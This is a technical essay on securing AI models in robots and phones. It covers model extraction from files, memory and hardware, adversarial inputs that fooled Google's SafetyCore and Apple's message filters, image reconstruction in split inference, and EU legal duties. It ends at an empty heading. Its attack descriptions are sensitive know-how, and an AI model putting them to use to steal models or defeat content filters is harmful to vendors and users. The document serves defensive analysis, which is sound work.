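# Security of AI systems on edge devices: stored models, data in transit and access to cloud APIs

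## Edge devices, cloud services and the ways in for an attacker

An edge device is a machine in the field, such as a car or a robot, that does some of its own computing. Many edge devices now carry trained AI models, which are made up of learned numbers called weights. Running a trained model on new input to get an output is called inference. Engineers run inference on the device because a local answer arrives sooner than one from a distant data centre, and because images that never leave the device are harder to leak. The largest models don't fit on a robot, so the robot also sends requests to cloud services, where a provider runs models on its own computers and gives customers access to them over the internet. The owner of such a system has to protect the model on every device, the network traffic, and the credentials for the cloud service.

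### One request, out and back

When a delivery robot meets roadworks on the pavement, its camera writes a frame into memory. A local model, whose weights the robot copied from storage into memory at start-up, turns the frame into labels and distances, such as "barrier, two metres" and "person, left". The control software brakes on that output alone, because waiting for a distant server could cause a collision. Legged robots can tolerate even less delay. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) reports that they correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second and warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss its footing on a staircase.

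Deciding what to do next is slower. The robot's software shrinks the image, adds a line of text, attaches a credential and sends everything over the mobile network to the provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). The credential is often an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use the cloud service on the owner's account. The connection uses TLS, the standard protocol that encrypts a connection and proves the server's identity. The provider's server decrypts the request, checks the credential, runs a much larger model and returns an answer. The robot's planning software turns the answer into motor commands, and the robot crosses the road.

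An attacker may be able to read, alter or block data at every handover on this path. Sabouri points out that a check at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. For example, a robot can correctly verify the cloud server's identity and still accept commands from a stranger's phone over Bluetooth.

The example fleet is an imaginary set of 2,000 such robots with a service life of ten years. Each robot holds a model with 3 billion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the file takes 6 GB, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Each robot calls the cloud model every 30 seconds for 8 hours a day, which makes 960 requests. The fleet makes 1.92 million requests a day, or about 67 a second if all the robots keep the same hours, and about 7 billion over ten years if they run every day. Since every robot carries the same file, a thief needs only one robot to steal the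 model. Someone who misuses one robot's credential at that robot's normal request rate adds 0.05% to the fleet's traffic, too little to notice in the daily total.

### What an attacker can take

Anyone who copies the 6 GB model can run it, sell it, or search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail. Obtaining a model's weights, structure or behaviour without permission is called model extraction. Attackers may also target the data: pictures of streets and front doors, maps, delivery addresses and the text of the requests.

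An attacker who can command a robot can also cause physical harm. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), about as much as a 15 kg weight after a fall of 1.5 metres, and enough to injure someone severely. An attacker with the robot's credential can also spend the owner's money at the cloud provider.

Some of these losses are easier to recover from than others. An owner can cancel a stolen credential within minutes and ship an update that locks an intruder out of the controls, but cannot take back a copied model or video of someone's hallway.

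Engineers classify data protection by whether the data is stored, moving or in use. The robot's model is stored while it is in the flash chip, moving while the vendor sends out a new version, and in use while the processor multiplies camera data by the weights. Ordinary encryption works for stored and moving data but does little for data in use, because the processor needs unencrypted numbers to do arithmetic.

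### Keys, hashes, signatures, certificates and protected hardware

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key, a short secret number, can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the data. This is fast enough for a 6 GB file, but both sides need the key, and a robot that decrypts its own model at start-up has to keep the key somewhere it can access. Encrypting a 6 GB model therefore still leaves a key to hide, though a common 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long.

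Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one published by the owner and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Two parties who have never met can therefore agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. Public-key operations are slow, so TLS uses them at the start of a connection to agree on a symmetric key, which then encrypts the data the two parties exchange.

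A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the 6 GB model changes. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash, so the robot can check a downloaded model by comparing its hash with the expected one. But an attacker who can swap the file can often swap the expected hash too, so the vendor signs the hash of the new model with a private key. The robot checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which it has carried since it left the factory. Anyone can make this check, but only the holder of the private key can sign. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a cloud server or robot number 1,417. A certificate authority signs it, and the device already trusts that authority's public key.

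Data in use can be protected in hardware by a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read or change. The TEE should keep its secrets even if an attacker controls the robot's whole operating system. Some TEEs are designed to withstand only hostile software, while others are also designed to withstand physical attacks on the chip. That difference matters a great deal for a robot that works on a public pavement, where an attacker can physically reach it.

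Some of this cryptography may not stay secure for ten years, because a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use today. Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to these methods faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had just disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use, but that the NSA and two other federal bodies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to decrypt later.

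For a delivery fleet those recordings may not matter much, since a picture of roadworks is out of date by evening, though customers' addresses stay sensitive for longer. The signature check is the bigger worry. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's priorities, which include firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. Firmware is the software built into a device, and the root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that all the device's other security checks depend on. Both may be difficult or impossible to update later, so a robot built in 2026 with an ageing signature method fixed in its chip may still have it in 2036.

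### Where the attacker stands

Which of these tools helps depends on where the attacker is. An attacker on the internet can only target systems that respond to their messages. A well-configured robot on a mobile network doesn't respond to unknown senders, so the remaining targets are the vendor's servers, the operator's account, and any device that an installer has left open.

Attackers can find an API even if it is unpublished. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology coined the name A2B (app-to-backend) for attacks in which someone reverse-engineers a public phone app, learns how it communicates with its servers, and then attacks those servers. @IT's *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識* points out that a company discloses this information when it distributes the app. Robot firmware presumably reveals just as much.

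Devices that accept connections from strangers can be attacked within hours of a flaw becoming public. VulnCheck, an American firm that tracks software flaws, published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a supermarket refrigeration controller. Its decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. French investigators also found XWEB controllers among the equipment that saboteurs broke into when they attacked the fridges of some 700 French supermarkets. VulnCheck considers that campaign unrelated to the attempts it recorded. The manufacturer stopped issuing fixes for the XWEB EVO in March 2026.

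An attacker on the same network or in radio range doesn't have to get through the firewall. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people in factories, had to patch a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* explains that anyone who could reach one network port on the controller could run commands on it without logging in. The company does not design its robots for direct access from the internet, so an attacker is more likely to reach them through a hijacked workstation on the same factory floor. When the flaw became public, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no reports of anyone exploiting it.

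Wireless links also let an attacker reach a device from the street outside. One of two attack chains against Unitree's G1 humanoid starts over Bluetooth, as The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). On the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi could open the admin page without a login, watch through the cameras and steer the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that Spain's cybersecurity agency, which published the flaw, knew of no fix.

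Anyone who has the device, whether a thief, a customer, a repair shop or the buyer of a scrapped robot, has the time and tools to open the case. This makes possession the natural position for stealing the stored model. What the holder extracts from one machine may also work on others. A researcher used the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to command a second over the internet. Since physical access can lead to remote access in this way, the positions are better read as starting points than as separate kinds of attacker.

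Lastly, an attacker may be inside the vendor or the cloud provider, as an employee, a contractor or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. TLS does not protect against such attackers, because the provider's server has to decrypt a request before the cloud model can process it. Someone who controls the vendor's update system can replace the software on all 2,000 robots. Sabouri also mentions a tunnelling service, disclosed in 2025, that kept Unitree robots connected to the manufacturer's servers without the operators' knowledge, giving the manufacturer a possible back door.

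How much skill these attacks require is disputed. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that anyone with current generative AI tools can automate attacks on consumer robots that once required deep knowledge of robot software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports a related case, in which researchers at the security firm Forescout used a search system built around Claude models to examine the networking software inside industrial and medical devices. They confirmed 99 flaws in 10 software packages, 66 of them new, for roughly $1,200 to $2,300 in model costs. The search took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, while an earlier project had needed some nine months of manual code analysis.

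That is a steep fall in price, but it was specialists who achieved it. Forescout's team drew on years of research into embedded software and wrote 32 scanning rules based on its own past cases. Testing and review confirmed fewer than a third of the 312 candidate flaws. The system also missed 49 of the 82 known flaws used as a check, and it had more trouble with faulty logic than with memory errors. The study supports the claim that finding flaws has become much cheaper for experts, but it doesn't establish whether non-experts could do the same.

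### Counting the flaws in robots

*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access to a system or network, and describes an early attempt to collect such mistakes for robots. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a new open database, built with help from the security firm VicOne, that covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise its Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne's announcement of its contest at the group's DEF CON event also promotes its services to robot makers. A company in that business gains from alarming vulnerability totals, which is a reason to examine what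 the totals contain.

The figures below come from Modern Robotics & A.I., a small British news site, and rest on data up to 16 November 2026.

| Records | Finding | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed | Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 (79%) |
| 1,134 assessed | Attack needs contact with the hardware | 8 (under 1%) |
| 255 robot-specific | Attack possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 (65%) |
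| 255 robot-specific | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 (50%) |
| 255 robot-specific | Serious physical safety effects possible, in the group's own judgement | 81 (32%) |

The group's site does not include an explanation of how it classed the other 229 of the 1,134 records. If the 255 robot records are among the 1,134, as seems likely, drones and AI software make up more than three quarters of the records behind the 79% figure. The 167 still support the claim that most robot flaws can be exploited without physical access to the robot.

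The fix rate can understate or overstate how well systems are protected. A flaw with no confirmed fix may already have been fixed. A released fix protects only the machines that have installed it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the rest. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an AI system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system compared website software before and after each fix, worked out the flaw and attacked sites still running the old version. The database has confirmed fixes for 90% of AI software records and a much lower share of robot records.

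The number of published flaws does not show how many attacks occur. VulnCheck puts the number of flaws published in 2026 at over 100,000, more than double the 2025 total, and the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, as Clubic reports. @IT finds a similar gap in public data. Between 2023 and 2026, the yearly number of published flaws roughly tripled, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by about 44%. Totals also rise when flaws become easier to find, as they did for Forescout, even if products are no less secure than before.

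The 8 hardware cases are the weakest evidence about stolen models. A database of this kind collects mistakes that somebody found and disclosed. If a vendor leaves 6 GB of unencrypted weights on a removable card, that poor design choice probably never gets a record, because the card works as intended. On the cloud side, flaws in a company's own web applications and APIs are also missing from the official counts because, as @IT notes, they receive no CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. Copying by an employee with access to the weights on the vendor's server isn't recorded either.

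## Choosing where the model runs and what must be protected

An owner has to examine the system itself to work out what a stolen model would cost them, since flaw counts don't show that. The work takes four steps, which are cheapest to do before choosing the hardware.

1. List every model and every data flow, including the files and code around each model.
2. For each entry, write down what an attacker would gain by reading it, changing it or blocking it.
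3. Decide whether the model runs on the device, in the cloud, or partly on each.
4. Write down the protection goals, and for each goal name the attacker it should hold against.

The usual mistake in the first step is to list only the weights. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found that Apple's text-message filter for US English stores its thresholds in a separate file, including the score of 0.85 a message needs to count as promotional. Anyone able to edit that number could alter what the filter does without changing the weights. The code that prepares the input also needs protection. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, describe an attack that changed only how apps resized or rotated images before the model received them. It worked on 81.56% of the 320 Android apps attacked.

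For the fourth step, *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models on phones, starts from the three standard security goals: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the model), integrity (outsiders can't change it) and availability (it keeps working). It adds a fourth, accountability (the owner can prove where a stolen copy came from). A goal should be specific enough for a security team to test, such as "someone who keeps one robot for a month cannot read the private weights" rather than "the model stays secret".

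### What a stolen model is good for

The simplest use of an extracted model is to run it. DeMistify is a research tool that pulls models out of phone apps and reuses them together with the app code they depend on. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 apps. A competitor who did this to a delivery robot would get the results of years of data collection for the price of one robot.

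A copy of the model also lets an attacker search offline for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a model *f* should give an image *x* the label *y*, and *L* measures how wrong its answer is. Training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect *L*, then adjusts the weights to reduce *L*. An attacker with a copy can do the same calculation for the pixels, looking for a change *δ* that makes *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than a chosen limit *ε*. The altered image is called an adversarial example. If *ε* is small, a person may not notice any difference. The attacker can try thousands of versions without the owner seeing them.

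An attacker without a copy of the model has to find or train a similar one, called a surrogate, and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, measured how much having a real copy helps the attacker. They searched 173,905 Android apps and obtained 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. TensorFlow Lite doesn't support the pixel calculation, so the team built a tool to convert the models into a format that does. The tool converted 226 of the 244 models, while existing converters had converted only 16.

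The team then attacked nine image classifiers, including models that recognised fruit, birds and skin cancer. It used 848 test images for the fruit model and 10,000 for each of the others, and counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Surrogate attacks succeeded 10.23% of the time, compared with 89.03% for attacks built on the converted copies, which also changed the image a hundred times less.

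Phone models often store their weights as 8-bit integers to save space, but this adds little further protection because the file also holds the scale *s* and the zero point *z* that turn a stored integer *q* back into an approximate weight, *w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*). The copy doesn't have to be exact, either. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested imperfect copies reconstructed from measurements of power use. With 5,000 or 20,000 recordings, depending on the assumed form of leakage, attacks built with these copies fooled the target as often as attacks built with an exact copy.

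An attack built on one copy of a model can work on every machine with the same weights (*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Agyemang and colleagues found that the iPhone and iPad copies of one Apple message filter were identical, and that the same invisible characters produced identical errors on both. The 2019 paper proposes generating new models after deployment, so that a stolen one soon stops being useful. Vendors of robot fleets would then have to safety-test models that keep changing, and I doubt many would accept that.

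Filters are an obvious target for this kind of search. Google's SafetyCore, which appeared on Android phones in November 2024, checks images for nudity on the phone, and Google Messages blurs the images it flags behind a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from a Pixel 6 and altered three harmless pictures until the copy classed them as explicit. Google Messages then blurred all three on an Android phone.

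The researchers, who work at the French company Skyld AI, say that the same method gets explicit pictures past the filter, and that all Android devices share the model. They left out a demonstration of the bypass for ethical reasons and gave no success rate in either direction. Their three pictures show that an attacker can use an offline copy to manipulate the live filter's results, but are too few to support the claim that an attacker can bypass it "regardless of the input". The altered pictures had to stay in an uncompressed or losslessly compressed format, since JPEG compression removes part of the change.

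Much cruder tricks can defeat text filters. Apple's message filter for Indian English sorted all 20 of Agyemang and colleagues' test messages correctly, but got 13 wrong after they inserted invisible characters between the letters. Apple's filters also labelled 8 or 9 of 10 made-up phishing messages as "transactional" without any tampering. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest checking what a model gets wrong on unaltered messages before spending money on hiding the model.

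It is less certain what a thief can learn about the training data. A thief could use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the training set, or model inversion to try to rebuild typical examples from it. Guyomard and colleagues tried inversion on SafetyCore and got nothing usable, probably because the pictures in each class were too varied. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a membership attack with up to 92% accuracy on models that recognise people's movements from wearable sensors. But the attacker in that study was the server that coordinated training across many devices, which had access to far more information than a thief with only the finished model file would. The risk is probably small for a model trained on streets in fifty cities, and larger for one trained on the corridors of a single hospital.

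Huang and colleagues stress that holding a phone's model doesn't give an attacker control over what the phone's owner feeds into it. A pavement robot is more exposed, because it films whatever is in the street and anyone can put up a poster. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) links copied driving models to altered traffic signs for the same reason. However, Zhou and colleagues' 89% is not an estimate for printed patterns, because they fed altered image files straight into the model, while a printed pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

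### Public base models and private fine-tuning

Many vendors download a public base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The first step of the procedure should record the base model and the fine-tuning separately, because only the fine-tuning can be secret.

The public part of a model helps an attacker. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model behind an app and uses it to build adversarial examples. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. They also describe ArrowMatch, which recovered a developer's disguised private weights by comparing them with the public originals. An owner who picks a well-known base model therefore gives attackers a good surrogate, however well the device protects the rest.

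The split can also reduce how much data must stay secret. Suppose the example fleet's vendor leaves the 3 billion base weights unchanged and adds 1% more as private weights. Only those 30 million weights, or 60 MB, need to stay secret. If fine-tuning has changed all 3 billion weights, the whole 6 GB does. In either case, the robot has to check the integrity of the whole file, because an attacker can do as much harm by altering a public weight as a private one.

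### Local, cloud and split inference

Local inference keeps the images on the device but exposes the model to whoever holds the device. Cloud inference keeps the model on a server, but the device must send its images there. Split inference runs the first layers of the model on the device and sends their output, a large block of numbers called intermediate values, to a server that runs the remaining layers. People often present split inference as a privacy measure because no images leave the device.

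| Attacker's position | Local inference | Cloud inference | Split inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the internet | Nothing, unless the device or the update server is open | The model's behaviour, through repeated queries | The behaviour of the server's layers, if the service accepts the attacker's queries |
| On the same network or in radio range | Size and timing of updates | Size and timing of encrypted requests | Size and timing of encrypted intermediate values |
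| Holding the device | The whole model and any saved images | The cloud credential and any saved images | The first layers, the credential and any saved images |
| Inside the vendor or cloud provider | The vendor's master copy and the update system | The model, every image sent and every answer | The server's layers, and images rebuilt from intermediate values |

The last cell is the weak point of split inference. If the device's layers are a function *g*, the server receives *z* = *g*(*x*) for an image *x*. Someone who has *z* and a copy of *g* can search for an image *x̂* that makes *g*(*x̂*) close to *z*, either by adjusting a guess step by step or by training a second network to reconstruct images from *z*. This works because *z* must contain enough information for the remaining layers to recognise what is in the picture, and in image networks it also keeps much of the picture's spatial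 layout.

Each extra layer makes the search harder because more images lead to nearly the same *z*. Divide-and-Conquer Inversion, a 2021 method, gets round this by splitting the device's layers into shallow blocks and reversing them one at a time. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that its designers tested it on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and needed none of the real training data. The designers recovered recognisable images from the values after as many as 42 convolutional layers, most of the network.

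The reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average squared error with the full brightness range, was 18.83 decibels. This is a typical error of about 11% of that range per pixel. The result on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.443, where 0 means identical. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call this high fidelity, which seems generous. An 11% error would blur a number plate, but it could easily still be clear that a person is standing in a doorway.

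An owner who chooses split inference should therefore apply the same access and retention rules to the intermediate values as to images. Splitting early doesn't necessarily save bandwidth either. The first group of layers in ResNet-50 turns a small colour picture of about 150,000 values into about 800,000 values.

### What the defence research leaves out

Researchers who work on devices have mostly studied how to hide the weights, which is a different problem from keeping the model's decisions correct. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched the literature from 2019 to 2025 and say they reviewed 71 works, a figure that seems to include ten earlier surveys. Of the 61 original studies, 17 describe attacks and 44 describe defences.

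Four of the 17 attack papers (24%) concern theft of the model, which the paper classes as intellectual property. The paper counts 27 of 44 defences (61%) against the same problem, although its abstract gives the share as half and its conclusion as around two thirds. Six of the attack papers (35%) concern adversarial attacks, but the paper reports finding no defence papers aimed at these or at attacks on availability, such as inputs that drain a battery.

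The imbalance is probably real, but the zero overstates it. The review's search terms for defences included trusted execution, obfuscation and differential privacy, all of which hide something, but not "robustness" or "adversarial training". Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, is a well-known defence, although Guyomard and colleagues warn that it often reduces accuracy. The review describes one system, FakeNN, as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but counts it under theft. It also classifies the attack study by Zhou and colleagues under intellectual property, even though the 89% reported there is the success rate of adversarial attacks.

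Owners risk spending their security budget on the threats that get the most research. A protected chip may stop a thief from copying the obstacle model, but it won't stop the model from mistaking a poster for an empty pavement. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models with full access to the weights. This takes little effort because the vendor already has the weights, and it shows how much damage an attacker could do with stolen ones.

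### Legal duties

In many countries, two United Nations regulations set the legal minimum for security in cars, vans, lorries and buses. A manufacturer has to meet them to get type approval, the official clearance to sell a vehicle model. Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system, under which the manufacturer assesses risks, reduces them and keeps watching for attacks after the sale. Its annex of threats includes extracting proprietary software from a vehicle, which seems to cover model files. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates, with protection against tampering and a record of the versions installed. The EU has required all new vehicles in these classes to comply with Regulation 155 since July 2024.

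The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most other connected products. It exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules on vehicle safety. Those rules define a motor vehicle as one designed to go faster than 25 km/h, so a delivery robot designed to move at walking pace comes under the Act.

The Act as adopted in 2024 sets two main dates, which later amendments may change. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, including those in products already on the market. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, including secure design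 and security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the product has a shorter life, so a robot expected to last ten years needs more than five years of updates.

### The choice for the example fleet

The obstacle model stays on the robot, and the planning model stays in the cloud, where a slow answer only delays a parcel. The fleet would gain nothing from splitting either model between the robot and the cloud. Braking would depend on the network connection if the obstacle model were split. Splitting the planning model would put part of it on every robot and still send the provider values from which someone could reconstruct the pictures.

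| Item | What an attacker gains | Location | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle model, thresholds and input code | A free copy, and a test bench for fooling 2,000 robots | Robot | Nobody can change them unnoticed, and the holder of one robot cannot read the private weights |
| Street images | Faces, front doors and routes | Robot, with reduced copies to the cloud | The robot deletes frames after use and blurs faces before sending |
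| Planning requests | Customers' addresses and habits | Cloud | Requests contain no names or addresses |
| Cloud credential | Free use of the planning model | Robot | A thief can misuse only one robot's allowance, and only briefly |

Keeping the weights secret is the security goal most likely to fail over ten years on public pavements. The vendor should therefore also test the obstacle model assuming an attacker has a copy, and give the robot a second way to detect obstacles, such as a distance sensor that can stop the motors regardless of the camera model's output.

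The robot must also stay safe when the link fails. At 1.5 metres a second, it travels 3 metres during a two-second wait for an answer, so it should stop before it asks. It should leave the kerb only with a complete plan for the crossing. If the connection drops halfway across, the robot finishes the crossing using its own sensors, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. If no answer arrives while it is still on the pavement, it moves out of people's way and tries again. After ten minutes without an answer, which is 20 missed requests at the normal rate, it can go back the way it came or wait for someone to collect it.

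An attacker with a radio jammer can cause an outage at will, so the robot must keep every security check in place during one. It should not fall back to an unencrypted connection or accept commands from a nearby phone. It should also discard the images it couldn't send. Otherwise, after a day offline, someone who steals the robot could find up to 960 street pictures in its memory.

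## How models are taken from storage, memory and physical signals

A thief with physical access to one of the fleet's robots can try to take the obstacle model in several ways. Reading a file takes almost no time or equipment, while recording a chip's radio emissions takes laboratory equipment and days of measurement. The thief may get the exact weights, the model's structure (the type, size and order of its layers), or only a substitute trained to behave like the original. Researchers judge a substitute by its fidelity, which Zhao and colleagues define as how closely it matches the target model.

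### Unprotected files

The easiest way to steal a model requires a computer and a copy of the software. Anyone can download a phone app and unpack it, and many developers leave the model inside as an ordinary file. On a robot, a thief would look for this file on the memory card or in a downloaded update. The file contains the whole model, including its exact weights.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of how often models can be taken from phone apps. It examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of those, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. Only 26% of the AI apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

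The team recognised encrypted files by their entropy, which measures how random the data looks, up to 8 bits per byte. Encrypted models scored very close to 8, while unencrypted ones mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also score high, so the team ruled those out separately. It didn't count scrambled layer names as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it. In a test, the search tool missed 30 of 219 known AI apps, so the real number of apps with local models was probably higher.

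Those apps are now at least six years old. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same tool on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The tool extracted 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of the distinct ones in readable form. The 2020 study's 41% is a share of apps rather than models, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show whether protection improved. However, the later team's yearly success rate rose between 2020 and 2023.

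Some of these files are presumably free public models, so the counts overstate the commercial loss. But they show that many developers never took the first step to protect their models.

### Encrypted files with the key beside them

The key that decrypts the model at start-up has to be stored on the robot or sent to it over the network. If the key is in the same storage as the encrypted file, a thief who copies the storage gets both. Encryption then only delays the thief, who has to find the key in the program code before recovering the whole model.

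Nayan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found this in phone apps, where the package contained the decryption key or the licence that releases it. Licences also didn't reliably tie a model to one customer. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same model licence. One licence appeared in apps from 12 companies, which the team took as a sign of illegal use.

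### Copying from memory during use

Hiding the key better doesn't protect the model once the robot has decrypted it for use. To take the model from memory, a thief needs control of the device's operating system and software that searches the memory while the model is running. The software is free, and phone owners can often get that level of control over their own phones. On a robot, the thief may need to exploit a security flaw, and vulnerability databases list many flaws of this kind.

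Sun and colleagues built such a tool and deliberately kept it simple, to represent a competent but not highly skilled attacker. It ran apps on a phone and searched memory for decrypted models. An extraction counted as a success only if the recovered data was a valid model and matched the encrypted file. The team extracted models from 66% of the protected apps, including some that the developer had encrypted several times. Vendors license the same model to many customers, so one extracted model may be used in many apps. Eighteen distinct models that the team recovered were in use in 347 apps.

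Nayan and colleagues recovered no complete models with the same tool. Only 27 of their distinct models were both encrypted and in a format the tool could handle, and they tried it on 10 of these, chosen at random. Some apps resisted the monitoring software or never started their AI functions. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. The tool also could not reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory.

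Ten failures are weak evidence that encryption works, because most of the problems were unrelated to encryption. The DeMistify tool's high success rate also suggests that persistence and better software can overcome them. Only the unusual model format would also be a problem on a robot. Someone holding a robot wouldn't need a bank account to make it load the model, for example, because the robot loads its obstacle model every time it starts.

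Huang and colleagues distinguish between gaining access to a model and recovering a usable copy. Their July 2026 survey concludes that stealing phone models remains "far from trivial", because some developers use their own encryption and AI software. They also regard attacks on running models as practical when the attacker owns the device, but much harder when someone else has it. The easier case applies to anyone who steals or buys a robot.

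### Models compiled into programs

A vendor can also compile the model, turning its layers into machine code for a particular chip. Vendors do this mainly for speed, but it also leaves no separate model file to copy. A thief can still copy the program and run it on the same kind of chip, but has to work out which layers and weights the code represents before retraining the model or calculating adversarial examples.

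Several tools now recover models from compiled programs. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, which analyses programs made with the TVM compiler and rebuilds a model that the attacker can train further. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool for an attacker who can copy the compiled model, run it and watch its memory. The tool aims to recover the model's structure and weights without prior knowledge of either. It is designed for the output of a standard compiler, so it may not work on models compiled with an unusual one.

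In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that runs a model's program and uses machine learning to identify the layers from what happens during the run. The tool doesn't rely on features of the code, so it works across different compilers and chips, including systems that use an interpreter to run the model step by step. They report high accuracy on programs that earlier tools couldn't handle. They also reverse-engineered a proprietary model from a closed-source compiler well enough to support grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows only part of the model, but they don't claim to have recovered an exact copy.

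Huang and colleagues describe the inherent limit of hiding a model in code as a problem of equivalence. However heavily the vendor disguises the weights, the program must still produce the original model's answers during normal use, and an attacker can study the values it calculates on the way. DynaMO, a tool that disguises weights by pairing up operations, reduced the share of recoverable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory.

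### Debug ports, buses and induced faults

Most ways of taking a model from storage, memory or physical signals require opening the case and connecting equipment to the circuit board. A debug port is a connector, or a few bare contacts, that engineers use during development to stop the processor and read its memory. If the manufacturer leaves the port active in the robots it sells, a thief can read the decrypted model without breaking into the operating system.

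Factories check chips for manufacturing defects by reading out internal values through a similar route, called a scan chain. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack in which reading the outputs of certain layers through the scan chain was enough to steal the model.

In the Hermes Attack, also described by Nayan and colleagues, researchers recorded the unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the bus that usually carries data between a separate graphics processor (GPU) and the rest of the computer. They recovered the complete model with its original weights, although the method depends on how much data the recording device can hold. Many edge computers have the GPU and main processor on the same chip, so there is no PCIe connection between them to tap.

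Attackers can also deliberately cause hardware faults. A short dip in the supply voltage at the right moment can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the check that keeps a debug port locked. The fault doesn't reveal any weights directly, but it can make one of the easier extraction methods possible.

DeepSteal uses rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the values stored nearby, so the pattern of flips reveals some bits of the model's weights. The attacker then trains a substitute model whose weights match those bits. The substitute behaves similarly to the original but is not an exact copy.

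Little code has been published for such attacks. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that rely on buses, test circuits, memory faults or side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, power use or radio emission. Only three of the 14 had public code. The team gave two graduate students up to a week per project and lists two of the three, DeepSteal and DeepSniffer, as reproduced. DeepSniffer infers a model's structure from memory and bus activity.

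Neither attack worked on the real-world models the team had collected. DeepSniffer couldn't use their log files, and DeepSteal's code supported only four outdated hardware architectures. A week is a short time for such an attack, and a thief after a valuable model could spend months. Still, the result shows that published attack code is rarely ready to use.

### Timing, power and electromagnetic signals

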